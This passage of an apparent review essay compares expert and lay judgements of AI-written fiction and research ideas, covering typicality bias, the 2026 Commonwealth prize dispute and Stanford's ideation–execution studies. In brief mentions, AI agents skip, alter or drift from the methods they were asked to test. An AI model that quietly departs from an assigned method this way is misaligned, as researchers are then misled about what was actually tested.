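The lay profile seems to support the idea, from the poetry and short-story studies, that general readers prefer AI writing because it is easier to read. People tend to judge something truer and better when it is easy to take in, often without noticing why. Psychologists call this effect processing fluency. On this account, general readers mistake the ease of AI prose for quality, and experts do so less because they have more practice with difficult texts.

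The film synopses only partly fit this account. The AI versions used shorter words, but their sentences were more complicated and longer (28 words on average against 25). Most readers would find them harder to read, yet the students preferred them. Asano and Bastos's study of fiction supports the account somewhat better. Texts that people and AI had produced together received the highest ratings for quality and the lowest for originality. Asano and Bastos attribute this to AI editing, which makes prose polished and accessible but removes style.

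To test properly whether ease of reading explains the AI's lead, researchers would have to vary difficulty separately from authorship. An editor could take a dozen human stories and a dozen AI stories and prepare an easy and a hard version of each, with the same events and images. General readers and experts would then rate them, each seeing only one version of a story, and reading times would show whether the hard versions were harder to read. If ease explains the lead, general readers should favour the easy versions whether a human or an AI wrote the original, and the lead should disappear between stories of equal difficulty. If experts marked down the hard versions as much as general readers did, ease could not explain why the two groups disagree.

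### Annotators' preference for typical text

The people whose choices train language models may have a similar leaning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and predictable. Their measure of typicality is the probability that a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no preference training, gives to a response. They then extend the reward from the Bradley–Terry model:

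r = (true usefulness) + α × (log-probability under the base model)

If α is above zero, annotators reward typical text beyond what its usefulness deserves.

To estimate α, the researchers needed pairs of equally useful responses. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

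Each standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would therefore win about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equally typical. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a larger figure, 17 to 19 percentage points, because it measures the change from one standard deviation less typical than the rival to one standard deviation more. This is a moderate preference for typical answers, but it could add up over many thousands of comparisons.

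Some of this effect may not be bias, because the pairs were matched only on correctness, and one of two equally correct answers can still be clearer, better organised or more complete. Clear writing is probably also more predictable, in which case α includes some justified preference for clarity. The researchers also found that, in four preference datasets, base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. That comparison doesn't control for quality at all, and in one of the datasets the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

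HelpSteer also differs greatly from literature, where there is often no correct answer and many responses are about equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues expect typicality to matter most in such cases, because it acts as a tiebreaker. In their formula, preference training raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1. With a power of 2, a joke that starts out four times as likely as an equally funny one ends up 16 times as likely. The measured α doesn't give the actual power, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per word-piece, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

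Other stages of training may also reduce variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes this loss to instruction tuning. When prompts asked for an even spread of choices, models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. The two causes could easily operate together.

### Different tastes or different skill

Even if better experiments confirmed the two profiles, they could reflect a difference in either taste or skill. Marco and colleagues favour taste, meaning that readers weigh the same qualities differently and there may be no universal standard of good writing. If the difference is one of skill, general readers value subtext as much as critics do but often miss it. The distinction matters for deciding whose taste should guide the training of language models, because it is easier to justify overruling readers who miss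 a quality than readers who value it less.

The *New Yorker* experiment gives some support to the skill explanation. Experts agreed unusually well on whether a story had a second level of meaning, with a kappa of 0.66, compared with 0.27 on whether it held together as a satisfying whole. This fits the idea that trained readers can find subtext in a text. But nearly all the *New Yorker* stories passed the subtext test and nearly all the AI stories failed it, which makes agreement easier. Experts who agree that a story has subtext may also still prefer it for reasons of taste, perhaps picked up in the same writing programmes.

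General readers probably disagree with critics partly because they miss things and partly because their tastes differ, and the mix depends on the quality in question. Missing a subtext is a failure to notice something, but readers don't need training to notice that GPT-4's synopses are more cheerful than Pron's, so if general readers prefer the cheerful ones, that looks like taste. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking general readers to choose between two stories, pointing out what the critics saw in each, and asking them to choose again. Readers who had missed something should move towards the critics' choice, while readers with different tastes should mostly keep their original choice. The researchers would also have to give some readers equally enthusiastic notes about the story the critics didn't choose, to check whether people were just deferring to the critics.

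## Field records from prize juries, product sales and crowdfunding

In two well-known studies of human-made work, done before ChatGPT existed, experts' judgements matched market results no better than the public's did. Experts would be expected to do better if they notice qualities that other people miss.

### Predicting sales and funding plays

*The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2014) used records from Quirky, a company that collected product ideas from the public, developed some of them and sold the resulting products. The records included the original descriptions of the ideas, the final designs and the sales figures. An online panel of consumers and a group of experts rated the original ideas.

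The consumers' ratings predicted success better than the experts' did, and a panel of only 20 consumers gave reliable predictions. A product from an idea one standard deviation better than another sold at a rate about 50% higher. Ratings of the raw ideas were a better predictor of how much consumers wanted the finished designs than that interest was of actual sales, presumably because price and advertising also affect sales.

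Using sales as the test favors consumers, because they decide what to buy. It would not show whether experts are better at predicting which products still work after five years. Sales figures also exist only for the ideas that Quirky made into products. If the company had already rejected ideas that any engineer would call hopeless, the test did not count experts' ability to spot them.

In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared crowds with experts in theatre, where one might expect their tastes to differ widely. They asked a national panel of theatre experts which play proposals from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter they would fund. The experts and the crowd agreed to a significant extent. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. Mollick and Nanda found no quantitative or qualitative difference in outcomes between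 those projects and the ones both groups supported.

So the experts' extra rejections didn't screen out the failures. But the study provides little evidence on whether the crowd passed over good plays, because plays that the experts liked and the crowd ignored usually had no money and so no production to assess. Backers may also include the director's friends, who give for reasons other than the quality of the proposal.

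### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Literary prizes also have real stakes, but the jury's choice is the outcome, and nothing later confirms it. The largest recent dispute concerns the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, for unpublished fiction from Commonwealth countries. *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (The Free Press, 2026) reports that a team of readers and then a five-judge panel, chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty, cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. The judges did not know the writers' names.

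The British literary magazine *Granta* published the five stories online in May. Within days, readers complained about "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner. Pangram's *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* (2026) recounts that the researcher Nabeel Qureshi pointed to the story's many sentences of the form "not X, not Y, but Z". Pangram sells a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and the program rated the whole story as AI-generated.

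The critics disliked the writing as well as its suspected origin. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* lists lines they found vague or meaningless, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Sharma Taylor, the Caribbean judge, had praised the story's language as precise and evocative. The trained judges admired prose that members of the public mocked, whereas in the rating studies general readers often liked AI writing and experts mostly didn't. But many of these critics had already heard the accusation, and an AI label lowers ratings. Readers who enjoyed the story also had less reason to post about it.

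Pangram's program then rated "The Bastion's Shadow" by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta as entirely AI-generated and "Mehendi Nights" by Sharon Aruparayil of India as partly AI-generated. According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), readers suspected Nazir's story from its prose and then ran the other four winners through the detector. For DeMicoli and Aruparayil, the readers' suspicion and the detector's score are therefore largely the same evidence. Digital Trends makes the evidence sound stronger than it was by saying that readers flagged three of the five winners and a detection tool supported their suspicions.

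*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, ran her own check by asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about Nazir's story. Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Digital Trends calls the check inconclusive, which is reasonable because a chatbot's opinion has no known error rate. *Granta* kept the stories online and promised, in a note above them, to do so until "definite evidence" appeared (quoted in Rowe, *Literary prize winner accused of using AI in award-winning story*).

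### What the organisers and writers replied

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, did not use AI detectors in the judging. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (May 2026) that uploading unpublished stories to a detector would raise problems of consent and ownership. All the shortlisted writers had told the foundation they used no AI, and she said the prize had to operate on trust until a reliable test existed.

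A month later, Farook (2026) announced the results of the foundation's review in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*. The foundation had interviewed all five winners about how they worked and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, again without using AI detectors. It was satisfied that nobody had used AI to write the winning stories, and on 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner.

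The three writers responded in different ways. Nazir told *The Observer* that a health condition makes it hard to work at a desk for long, so he dictates into his phone and then edits lightly on the keyboard. He completed six or seven drafts this way, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

Aruparayil denied using AI at any stage and said she had the documents to prove it. She also tested the detector. In The Indian Express' *‘The mob believes the machine’*, she says it classified a section with short sentences as AI, then as fully human after she added three Marathi words and removed one word from a list of three.

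DeMicoli told WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight* (2026) that parts of his story come from pieces he had published since 2010, in some cases word for word. Of the claims made, this is the easiest for outsiders to check. ChatGPT did not exist in 2010, so a match would clear those passages. He also objected that people had tested the published version, which contained editors' revisions and rewritten passages, while the judges had read his manuscript. *Granta*'s note mentions only copy-editing, which would make that explanation less plausible.

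### How much a detector score proves

Chance errors by the detector are unlikely to explain three flags among five stories. If a detector wrongly flagged one human story in 50, and its errors were independent, it would flag three or more of five human stories about once in 13,000 contests.

The mistakes may not be independent, though, because one panel chose all five stories. If the panel liked a polished style full of imagery, and the detector tends to mistake that style for AI prose, it could wrongly flag several winners. Pangram says it found no such flags among the prize's winners from earlier years, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence is weaker if Pangram trained its detector on those stories, which have been online for years, or if human writers have since picked up habits from chatbots.

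It is also unclear how often detectors misjudge writers like these. A 2023 Stanford study found that detectors wrongly labelled over 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. That study predates Pangram's program, and NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives of this kind. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, still warns against accusing anyone on the basis of a detector's score alone.

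The foundation's review also has weaknesses. The foundation had a reputation to protect, and its statement lists the types of document it examined without describing their contents. Successive drafts show that somebody worked on a text, but that person may have been revising a chatbot's sentences. The detector scores were a good reason to investigate, and on the public evidence, the review's finding is more likely to hold for some of the stories than for all of them.

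The case therefore can't show whether expert judges prefer AI fiction. The jury chose five human stories if the foundation is right, but if Pangram is right, at least two AI stories got past several rounds of experienced readers. Even in the second case, the success rates of AI and human entries can't be compared, because nobody knows how many AI stories the same readers rejected.

The foundation has since delayed opening the 2027 prize until January to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026). *Granta* has stopped publishing the winners.

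Two other prizes investigated similar accusations in 2026 and reached opposite decisions. One was the Caine Prize for African Writing. Pangram's AI detector flagged almost all of the winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, as AI-generated, but had rated all 25 previous winners as human. NPR reports that the organisers examined Kundizeza's drafts and their timestamps, found that he had spent 27 hours on the story, and let the award stand.

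In France, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt removed a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an investigation. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that Orélien's publisher dropped him when an outside review reportedly found traces of AI in the metadata of his working files, though the publisher could not say how much AI he had used. Orélien denies that a machine wrote any sentence of the book. Working files can help or hurt a writer's case, and they are better evidence than a detector's score because they record how a text was written.

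### Prizes for work that did use AI

In one undisputed case from 2023, Shen Yang entered *The Land of Machine Memories* in a Chinese science fiction competition and won a second prize. AI generated the text over 66 rounds of prompting, and Shen edited some of it. The rules allowed this. According to Yu, the organiser knew about the experiment and hid it from the judges, which makes the contest close to a blind evaluation.

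Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) reports that the judges disagreed about the work's quality and that at least one easily recognised the machine prose. The honour was also smaller than the headlines implied, since eighteen stories shared second prize and 90 of roughly 200 entries received some award. The result shows that AI fiction from 2023 could satisfy a jury at that level, which is much easier than coming first among thousands.

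In 2021, a collection of poems by a weaker model, GPT-2, won a stricter prize, Slovakia's annual award for the best original book of poetry. The collection appeared under the name Liza Gennart. Two people had trained the model on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. Human selection may explain much of the book's success, as it did with the GPT-2 poems that Köbis and Mossink tested.

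Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award, for short fiction based on scientific ideas, accepts AI-assisted entries and counts them. In February 2026 the organiser, Nikkei, reported that AI had contributed to 491 of 2,107 entries (23%), up from 93 of 1,657 (6%) the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI.

The writers who used AI may have won for other reasons. They chose to use it, and they may have been more experienced or worked harder than those who didn't. The general division also had only four winners, so chance could have played a part. If AI made no difference and the division had the same share of AI entries as the whole contest, three or more of the four winners would still have used AI about one time in 25.

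The winners also used AI in very different ways. The grand prize winner apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, according to Yu. Another winner rewrote material that ChatGPT had drafted, changing the ending and correcting its logic. A third said the work felt more like choosing than writing. Only the last two cases provide much evidence about AI prose, and in both a person decided what to keep.

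### Readers' votes and readers' habits

Ordinary readers have also voted AI fiction into first place. In 2025 a fantasy novel about an office worker with a magical talent for tidying won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award from the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said AI had generated a large majority of it. AlphaPolis then banned AI-generated entries and cancelled the printed book and the comic adaptation, according to Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize*.

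Something similar happened at Jump Rookie, a Japanese site for new comic artists. Amber V's *Shonen Jump publisher disqualifies AI-generated manga after it ranked no. 1* reports that an AI-generated series reached first place in a contest ranking before the staff disqualified it. The comic that replaced it at the top had 11,700 hits. A hit shows that somebody opened a free page, which is weaker evidence of demand than buying a book. The publisher's cancellation of the AlphaPolis novel also removed the best chance to find out whether its fans would pay for it.

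In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT that users had agreed to share. More than a third involved generating fiction, including role play, fan fiction and erotica. The conversations come from the WildChat dataset and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since replaced.

That is substantial demand, but a third of conversations doesn't mean a third of users, because a small number of heavy users produced much of the fiction. One of them returned to the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. The users had also chosen to talk to a chatbot, so their habits don't show what the wider reading public wants.

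The repetition is also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues accept that some people ask again because the story is not yet right, but think many enjoy endless variations on a plot they already like. Either way, these readers value getting a particular story immediately and being able to change it. Juries that compare finished texts don't assess those advantages, and neither do the blind ratings, so AI fiction could attract a large audience even if its prose were no better than a human writer's.

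## The experiment that carried out AI and human research ideas

Three computer scientists at Stanford University collected research ideas from researchers and from a language model, and had experts rate them as written proposals. They then paid other researchers to carry out ideas assigned to them at random, and had experts judge the finished projects. General readers took no part at either stage. The random assignment allowed a fairer comparison of AI and human work than prizes or sales figures usually allow, since nobody decides at random which works get published or sold.

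### Writing and choosing the proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, including 24 who did both. All the ideas were for new prompting methods, because such projects need little computing power. They covered seven topics, including mathematics, coding and social bias.

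Each writer chose a topic and had ten days to produce one proposal. Writers received $300, plus $1,000 for the five proposals that reviewers scored highest. They spent five and a half hours on average. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so these good researchers submitted ordinary ideas that were probably not their best.

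The AI ideas came from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. For each topic, the program collected up to 120 papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. Claude ranked these by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, with a point for each win. For every human proposal, the researchers took a top-ranked AI proposal on the same topic. Si also selected 49 proposals from the same pool by hand, and 17 of them were also in Claude's selection.

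The study therefore compared one idea from each person with the top 49 of roughly 1,400 AI ideas. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a comparison of two processes for generating and selecting ideas. That is a fair test for a laboratory deciding where to get its ideas, since a program can write thousands of them cheaply, but the result doesn't show that a typical AI idea beats a typical human one.

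All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style to hide which came from AI and which from people. In a small test, experts who tried to tell them apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, and a longer proposal may look more thorough.

### The experts' ratings of the proposals

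The reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about 32 minutes on each, and scored every proposal from 1 to 10. For novelty, the human ideas averaged 4.84, Claude's selection 5.64 and Si's selection 5.81. The lead over the human ideas remained statistically significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point.

The other results were less clear. The ideas Claude selected scored higher than the human ideas on excitement, 5.19 to 4.55, but the difference was not significant when each idea counted as one data point. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness and slightly lower on feasibility, but chance could explain both differences.

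Reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers could see results.

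Reviewers also gave feasibility almost no weight. A proposal's overall score correlated at 0.85 with its excitement score but only 0.10 with its feasibility score, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An exciting idea could therefore get a high overall score even if it would be very hard to carry out.

### Carrying out the ideas

For the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 66 researchers, 43 of whom finished. Each researcher listed topics they could work on and was given a random idea from those topics, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. Of the finished projects, 19 used human ideas and 24 used AI ideas. One person dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons.

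The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They handed in their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five for each project, and spent about 52 minutes on each review.

Participants earned $20 an hour, plus a $600 bonus for each finished project and $50 for each review, for a total of more than $120,000. The Stanford team had earlier tried a cheaper option, having an AI agent write and run the code, but found the results misleading because the agent often skipped or changed steps of the method it was supposed to test.

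There is little sign that the researchers worked less carefully on the AI ideas, which would have made the comparison unfair. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for how faithfully the project followed the original idea (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and exactly the same marks for code quality. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, but those working on AI ideas were also somewhat more familiar with their topics.

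### Scores before and after

The ideation score is the rating of the written proposal, and the execution score is the rating of the finished project. Four measures appeared on both review forms.

| Measure | Human ideas: ideation → execution | AI ideas: ideation → execution | Extra fall for AI ideas | p-value for extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
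| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

Trying an idea should change its effectiveness score more than its other scores, because the effectiveness score at the ideation stage was only a forecast. The AI ideas' score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, a drop of 1.88 before rounding. The human ideas' score fell from 4.83 to 4.78, a drop of 0.05, so the AI ideas fell by 1.83 points more.

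The human projects also scored low. On the second review form, an effectiveness score of 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means roughly no improvement. Both groups averaged below 5. For the overall score, 4 means "not good enough" for a major conference and 3 means a clear rejection, so reviewers would have rejected the average project from either group.

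The average scores for human ideas stayed steady, but individual scores changed a lot, with some rising and others falling. Among human ideas, the correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was 0.02. Among AI ideas it was 0.17, and the correlation for excitement was −0.32, so the more exciting AI proposals tended to become the less exciting projects. With only 19 human and 24 AI projects, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and they are no evidence that experts could predict the success of human proposals any better than that of AI proposals.

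### Which differences are statistically secure

The AI ideas' larger fall is significant on all four measures by the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05, even after an adjustment for testing several measures at once. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

Whether the human ideas also finished significantly ahead depends on whether each review or each idea counts as one data point. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, human ideas led significantly on excitement, effectiveness, soundness (which reviewers rated only at the project stage) and the overall score, but not on novelty. When they averaged the reviews and counted each of the 43 ideas once, the human lead was not significant on any of the four measures in the table, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.59.

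Human ideas lead by about 0.7 points on effectiveness whether the analysis counts each review or each idea as a separate data point. But if a method fails, all four of its reviewers see the same failure and mark the project down, so counting reviews separately treats one failed method as four. Counting ideas is the better choice because the question is whether AI ideas in general turn out worse. The test on reviews was also one-sided, meaning it could detect only a human lead, which makes significance easier to reach. Si and colleagues accept that they could not confirm their preregistered prediction that the two groups' execution scores would differ.

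Si and colleagues explain that the extra fall is significant, although the final lead isn't, because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the differences in quality between ideas. That would help if good proposals had tended to become good projects, but the correlations between scores at the two stages were close to zero. When scores vary equally at both stages, subtracting one from the other reduces the random variation only if their correlation is above 0.5, and increases it if the correlation is lower.

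A more likely reason is that the extra fall is larger than the final gap. On effectiveness, the AI ideas began 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and ended 0.66 points behind, so they fell 1.83 points further. Nearly two thirds of that extra fall was the loss of their initial lead. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better in the end.

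### Why the AI ideas fell further

Si and colleagues first checked whether the changes researchers made to the experiments had hurt the AI ideas. Researchers made a similar number of changes to both kinds of idea, an average of 3.1 for each AI idea and 2.9 for each human one, but the AI plans were less realistic. One named a set of ethical dilemmas that does not exist. Six proposed having people, such as native speakers or cultural experts, judge the model's output, and the researchers used automatic checks instead each time to save time and money. They did not replace human evaluation in this way for any of the human ideas.

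Losing that part of the plan could have lowered an idea's score. Reviewers had liked "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", an AI idea, partly because native speakers would assess the results. In the finished project a language model assessed them instead, and a reviewer criticised this. But these cases don't explain the gap between AI and human ideas. When Si and colleagues left out all six affected ideas, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores still fell 1.87 points more than the human ideas' scores, compared with 1.83 points when all ideas were included.

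The reviewers' written comments suggest a better explanation. At the proposal stage, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One gave a favourable opinion "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", while admitting that the method might well fail. At the project stage, almost every reviewer discussed the results. The method in "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for instance, did little better than a basic prompt asking the model for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned at the proposal stage.

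Reviewers seem to have cared about effectiveness about as much at both stages. Its correlation with the overall score was 0.64 for proposals and 0.65 for finished projects. When they reviewed the proposals, however, they could only guess how effective the ideas would be.

This explains why scores might fall, but reviewers gave the human proposals the same benefit of the doubt, and those mostly kept their scores. The difference may lie in what each group proposed. In the 2024 reviews, experts often found the human ideas modest and close to existing work. One wrote that an idea would not be groundbreaking "but it will probably work". They often found the AI ideas original but vague about how to carry out individual steps. A reviewer can assume that there is a workable way to do those steps, but the person carrying out the project has to find it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has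 tested it. One possible test would be to make some of the AI proposals more specific before experts rate them.

The fall in novelty needs a different explanation, because trying an idea does not make it less new. The AI ideas' novelty score fell from 5.78 to 4.73. The first score is close to the level that the second form describes as original enough for a new paper, and 4.73 is below that level. Perhaps the reviewers looked more closely, since they spent over 50% longer on each review. A method with an impressive name may also turn out to resemble older ones once somebody writes out its prompts. Or reviewers may have scored failed projects lower on every quality, including novelty. Novelty scores tended to fall most for the ideas whose overall scores fell most (a correlation of 0.81), which fits all three explanations.

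### Other possible explanations

Part of the fall may be due to luck in the ideation scores. Each proposal had only two to four reviewers, so an idea sometimes scored high because its reviewers were generous. Across all 49 ideas in each group, the AI ideas led the human ones on expected effectiveness by 0.38 points, or 0.47 for Si's selection. Among the ideas that people carried out, the lead was 1.17. If luck explains the larger lead, a new panel reading the same proposals would have put the AI ideas only about 0.4 points ahead, even if nobody had run an experiment. Luck could therefore account for up to 0.8 of the 1.83 points.

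But luck can't explain all of the extra fall. On novelty, the AI lead was almost the same among all the ideas (0.76 for Claude's selection) as among those that people carried out (0.87), so luck would explain at most about 0.1 of the 1.04 points. Even on effectiveness, at least a full point remains, though nobody has tested whether this is significant.

The panels also differed. Judging by the names in the acknowledgements, only 19 of the 58 project reviewers had also reviewed proposals. A stricter panel would have lowered both groups' scores, but the human ideas' scores stayed about the same on three of the four measures, so strictness doesn't explain the difference between the groups. A panel with different tastes could still have treated the groups differently, for example by caring less about bold ideas. If the project reviewers had also rated some of the original proposals without seeing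 any results, their ratings would have separated the effect of the experiments from both luck and the change of panel.

The blinding may have been imperfect too. Si and colleagues list eight randomly chosen projects as examples. All five AI titles consist of a catchy name, a colon and an explanation, as in "Adaptive Semantic Masking: A Dynamic Prompting Approach for Robust Language Model Defense", while none of the three human titles do. A reviewer who spotted the pattern could have guessed the source and marked the AI ideas down. But the AI proposals already had titles of this kind at the earlier stage, where they scored higher, so recognisable titles would explain the fall only if reviewers had become more hostile to AI in the meantime.

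Another concern is that the AI ideas had been selected for how good they looked on paper. Selecting the best-looking few percent of a large pool will pick some ideas that look better than they are, whoever wrote them. If each human had written 200 ideas and submitted the most impressive one, the human scores might have fallen as well. How much this matters depends on who selected the ideas. On the ideas in the 2024 study, Claude's rankings matched the reviewers' scores only 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, so Claude can't have selected very strongly for what reviewers liked. The ideas Si selected scored higher than Claude's picks on all five measures, so the concern is more serious for any of Si's picks that people carried out.

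The ban on changing the method may also have affected the results. Li and Chen (2026) argue in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that a published paper's idea is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. Under the study's rules, someone whose method failed in the first week could not replace the weak part. This may have hurt ambitious, loosely specified ideas more than modest ones. The execution scores therefore measure how well an idea works as written, and a good researcher might have got more out of it by revising it.

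The studies also cover only prompting methods in one field. The experiment was possible because such projects take little time and money. But a new prompt can fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the idea, for example because the model may already do well without it. In biology or physics, the gap between proposals and projects could be larger or smaller.

### Evidence from newer models

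*The Ideation-Execution Gap* appeared at ICLR in 2026, but its AI ideas date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. Newer models might narrow the gap by proposing methods that work more often, or widen it by writing more persuasive proposals for methods that don't work.

The closest recent evidence covers only proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The six models included Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both from July 2026.

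A language model measured the overlap by comparing each real paper with the most similar proposals on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Papers by different human researchers overlap only partly, so that overlap served as the human baseline. The AI proposals' overlap with the real papers was about 18% of this baseline. The proposals matched the papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and plans.

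A proposal with a low match might still describe a good idea that nobody has had yet. Zhong and colleagues checked this with a blind expert review. The experts rated the AI proposals below the real papers, with the smallest difference in presentation and the largest in expected success. The proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so they were probably not overlooked opportunities.

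Experts had rated the AI proposals higher in the 2024 study, but the human side of the comparison was much stronger in 2026, so the change in results doesn't show that AI ideas have got worse. The 2024 volunteers wrote down an idea in a few hours, while the 2026 papers came from people who had chosen a project, carried it out and presumably revised or dropped what failed. At least four of the six models were also the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, so the best current models might do better. In both studies, the AI proposals were weak on whether the method would work, though in 2024 this showed only after people had carried out the ideas, while in 2026 the experts saw it in the proposals.

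*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also compares the overall range of AI ideas with that of ideas in published papers, again without carrying any of them out. Judging untested ideas by their text remains unreliable. Li and Chen ran a blind test of 26 pairs, each containing a version the researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. In ten of the pairs, the rewrite was judged better from the text alone.

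Other evidence suggests that novelty is a poor guide to what will work. In MLRC-Bench, a set of seven research competitions, AI agents propose and implement methods, and hidden tests measure the results. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.06 between ratings of a method's novelty and its measured effectiveness, so choosing the most novel proposals would not have helped anyone find the effective ones. The novelty ratings can still be accurate, because a new method can fail.

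Choosing projects by their likely results would be more useful if anyone could predict those results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) describes a test of this skill built from published papers. Each question gives a research goal and two competing ideas, and the correct answer is the idea that performed better in the experiments. Such a prediction can be right or wrong, unlike a rating for excitement. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) instead concerns improving a group of ideas before anyone carries them out. Si and others have also begun to use execution results to train models.

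If AI agents could carry out ideas reliably, repeating the 2025 experiment would cost far less, but their record so far is mixed. *CodeScientist*, a system that designs and runs its own experiments, tested machine-generated ideas in hundreds of automated runs and reported 19 discoveries. After outside reviews, code checks and replication attempts, six were judged at least minimally sound and slightly new. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six AI agents attempt four complete research projects, and three of the projects failed during implementation or evaluation. One problem was that the agents drifted from the planned method when it proved difficult. Neither study included human ideas for comparison, and when an agent fails it is hard to tell whether the idea or the agent was at fault. The 2025 study largely avoided this problem by using trained researchers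 and having reviewers check how closely each one had followed the original idea.

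## Close review of AI-written research papers and proposals

Some AI systems now carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper, and a few of their papers have passed blind peer review. Conference reviewers usually have a few hours and see only the paper. People who knew more about the question, had the code, or were looking for a particular fault have found serious problems in AI-generated research. They mostly examined different papers from the ones that passed, so the two kinds of review are hard to compare directly.

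### AI papers that passed blind review

The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI and its university partners, proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Workshops are smaller meetings that accept preliminary work, and this one specialised in negative and unexpected results. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which. One AI paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

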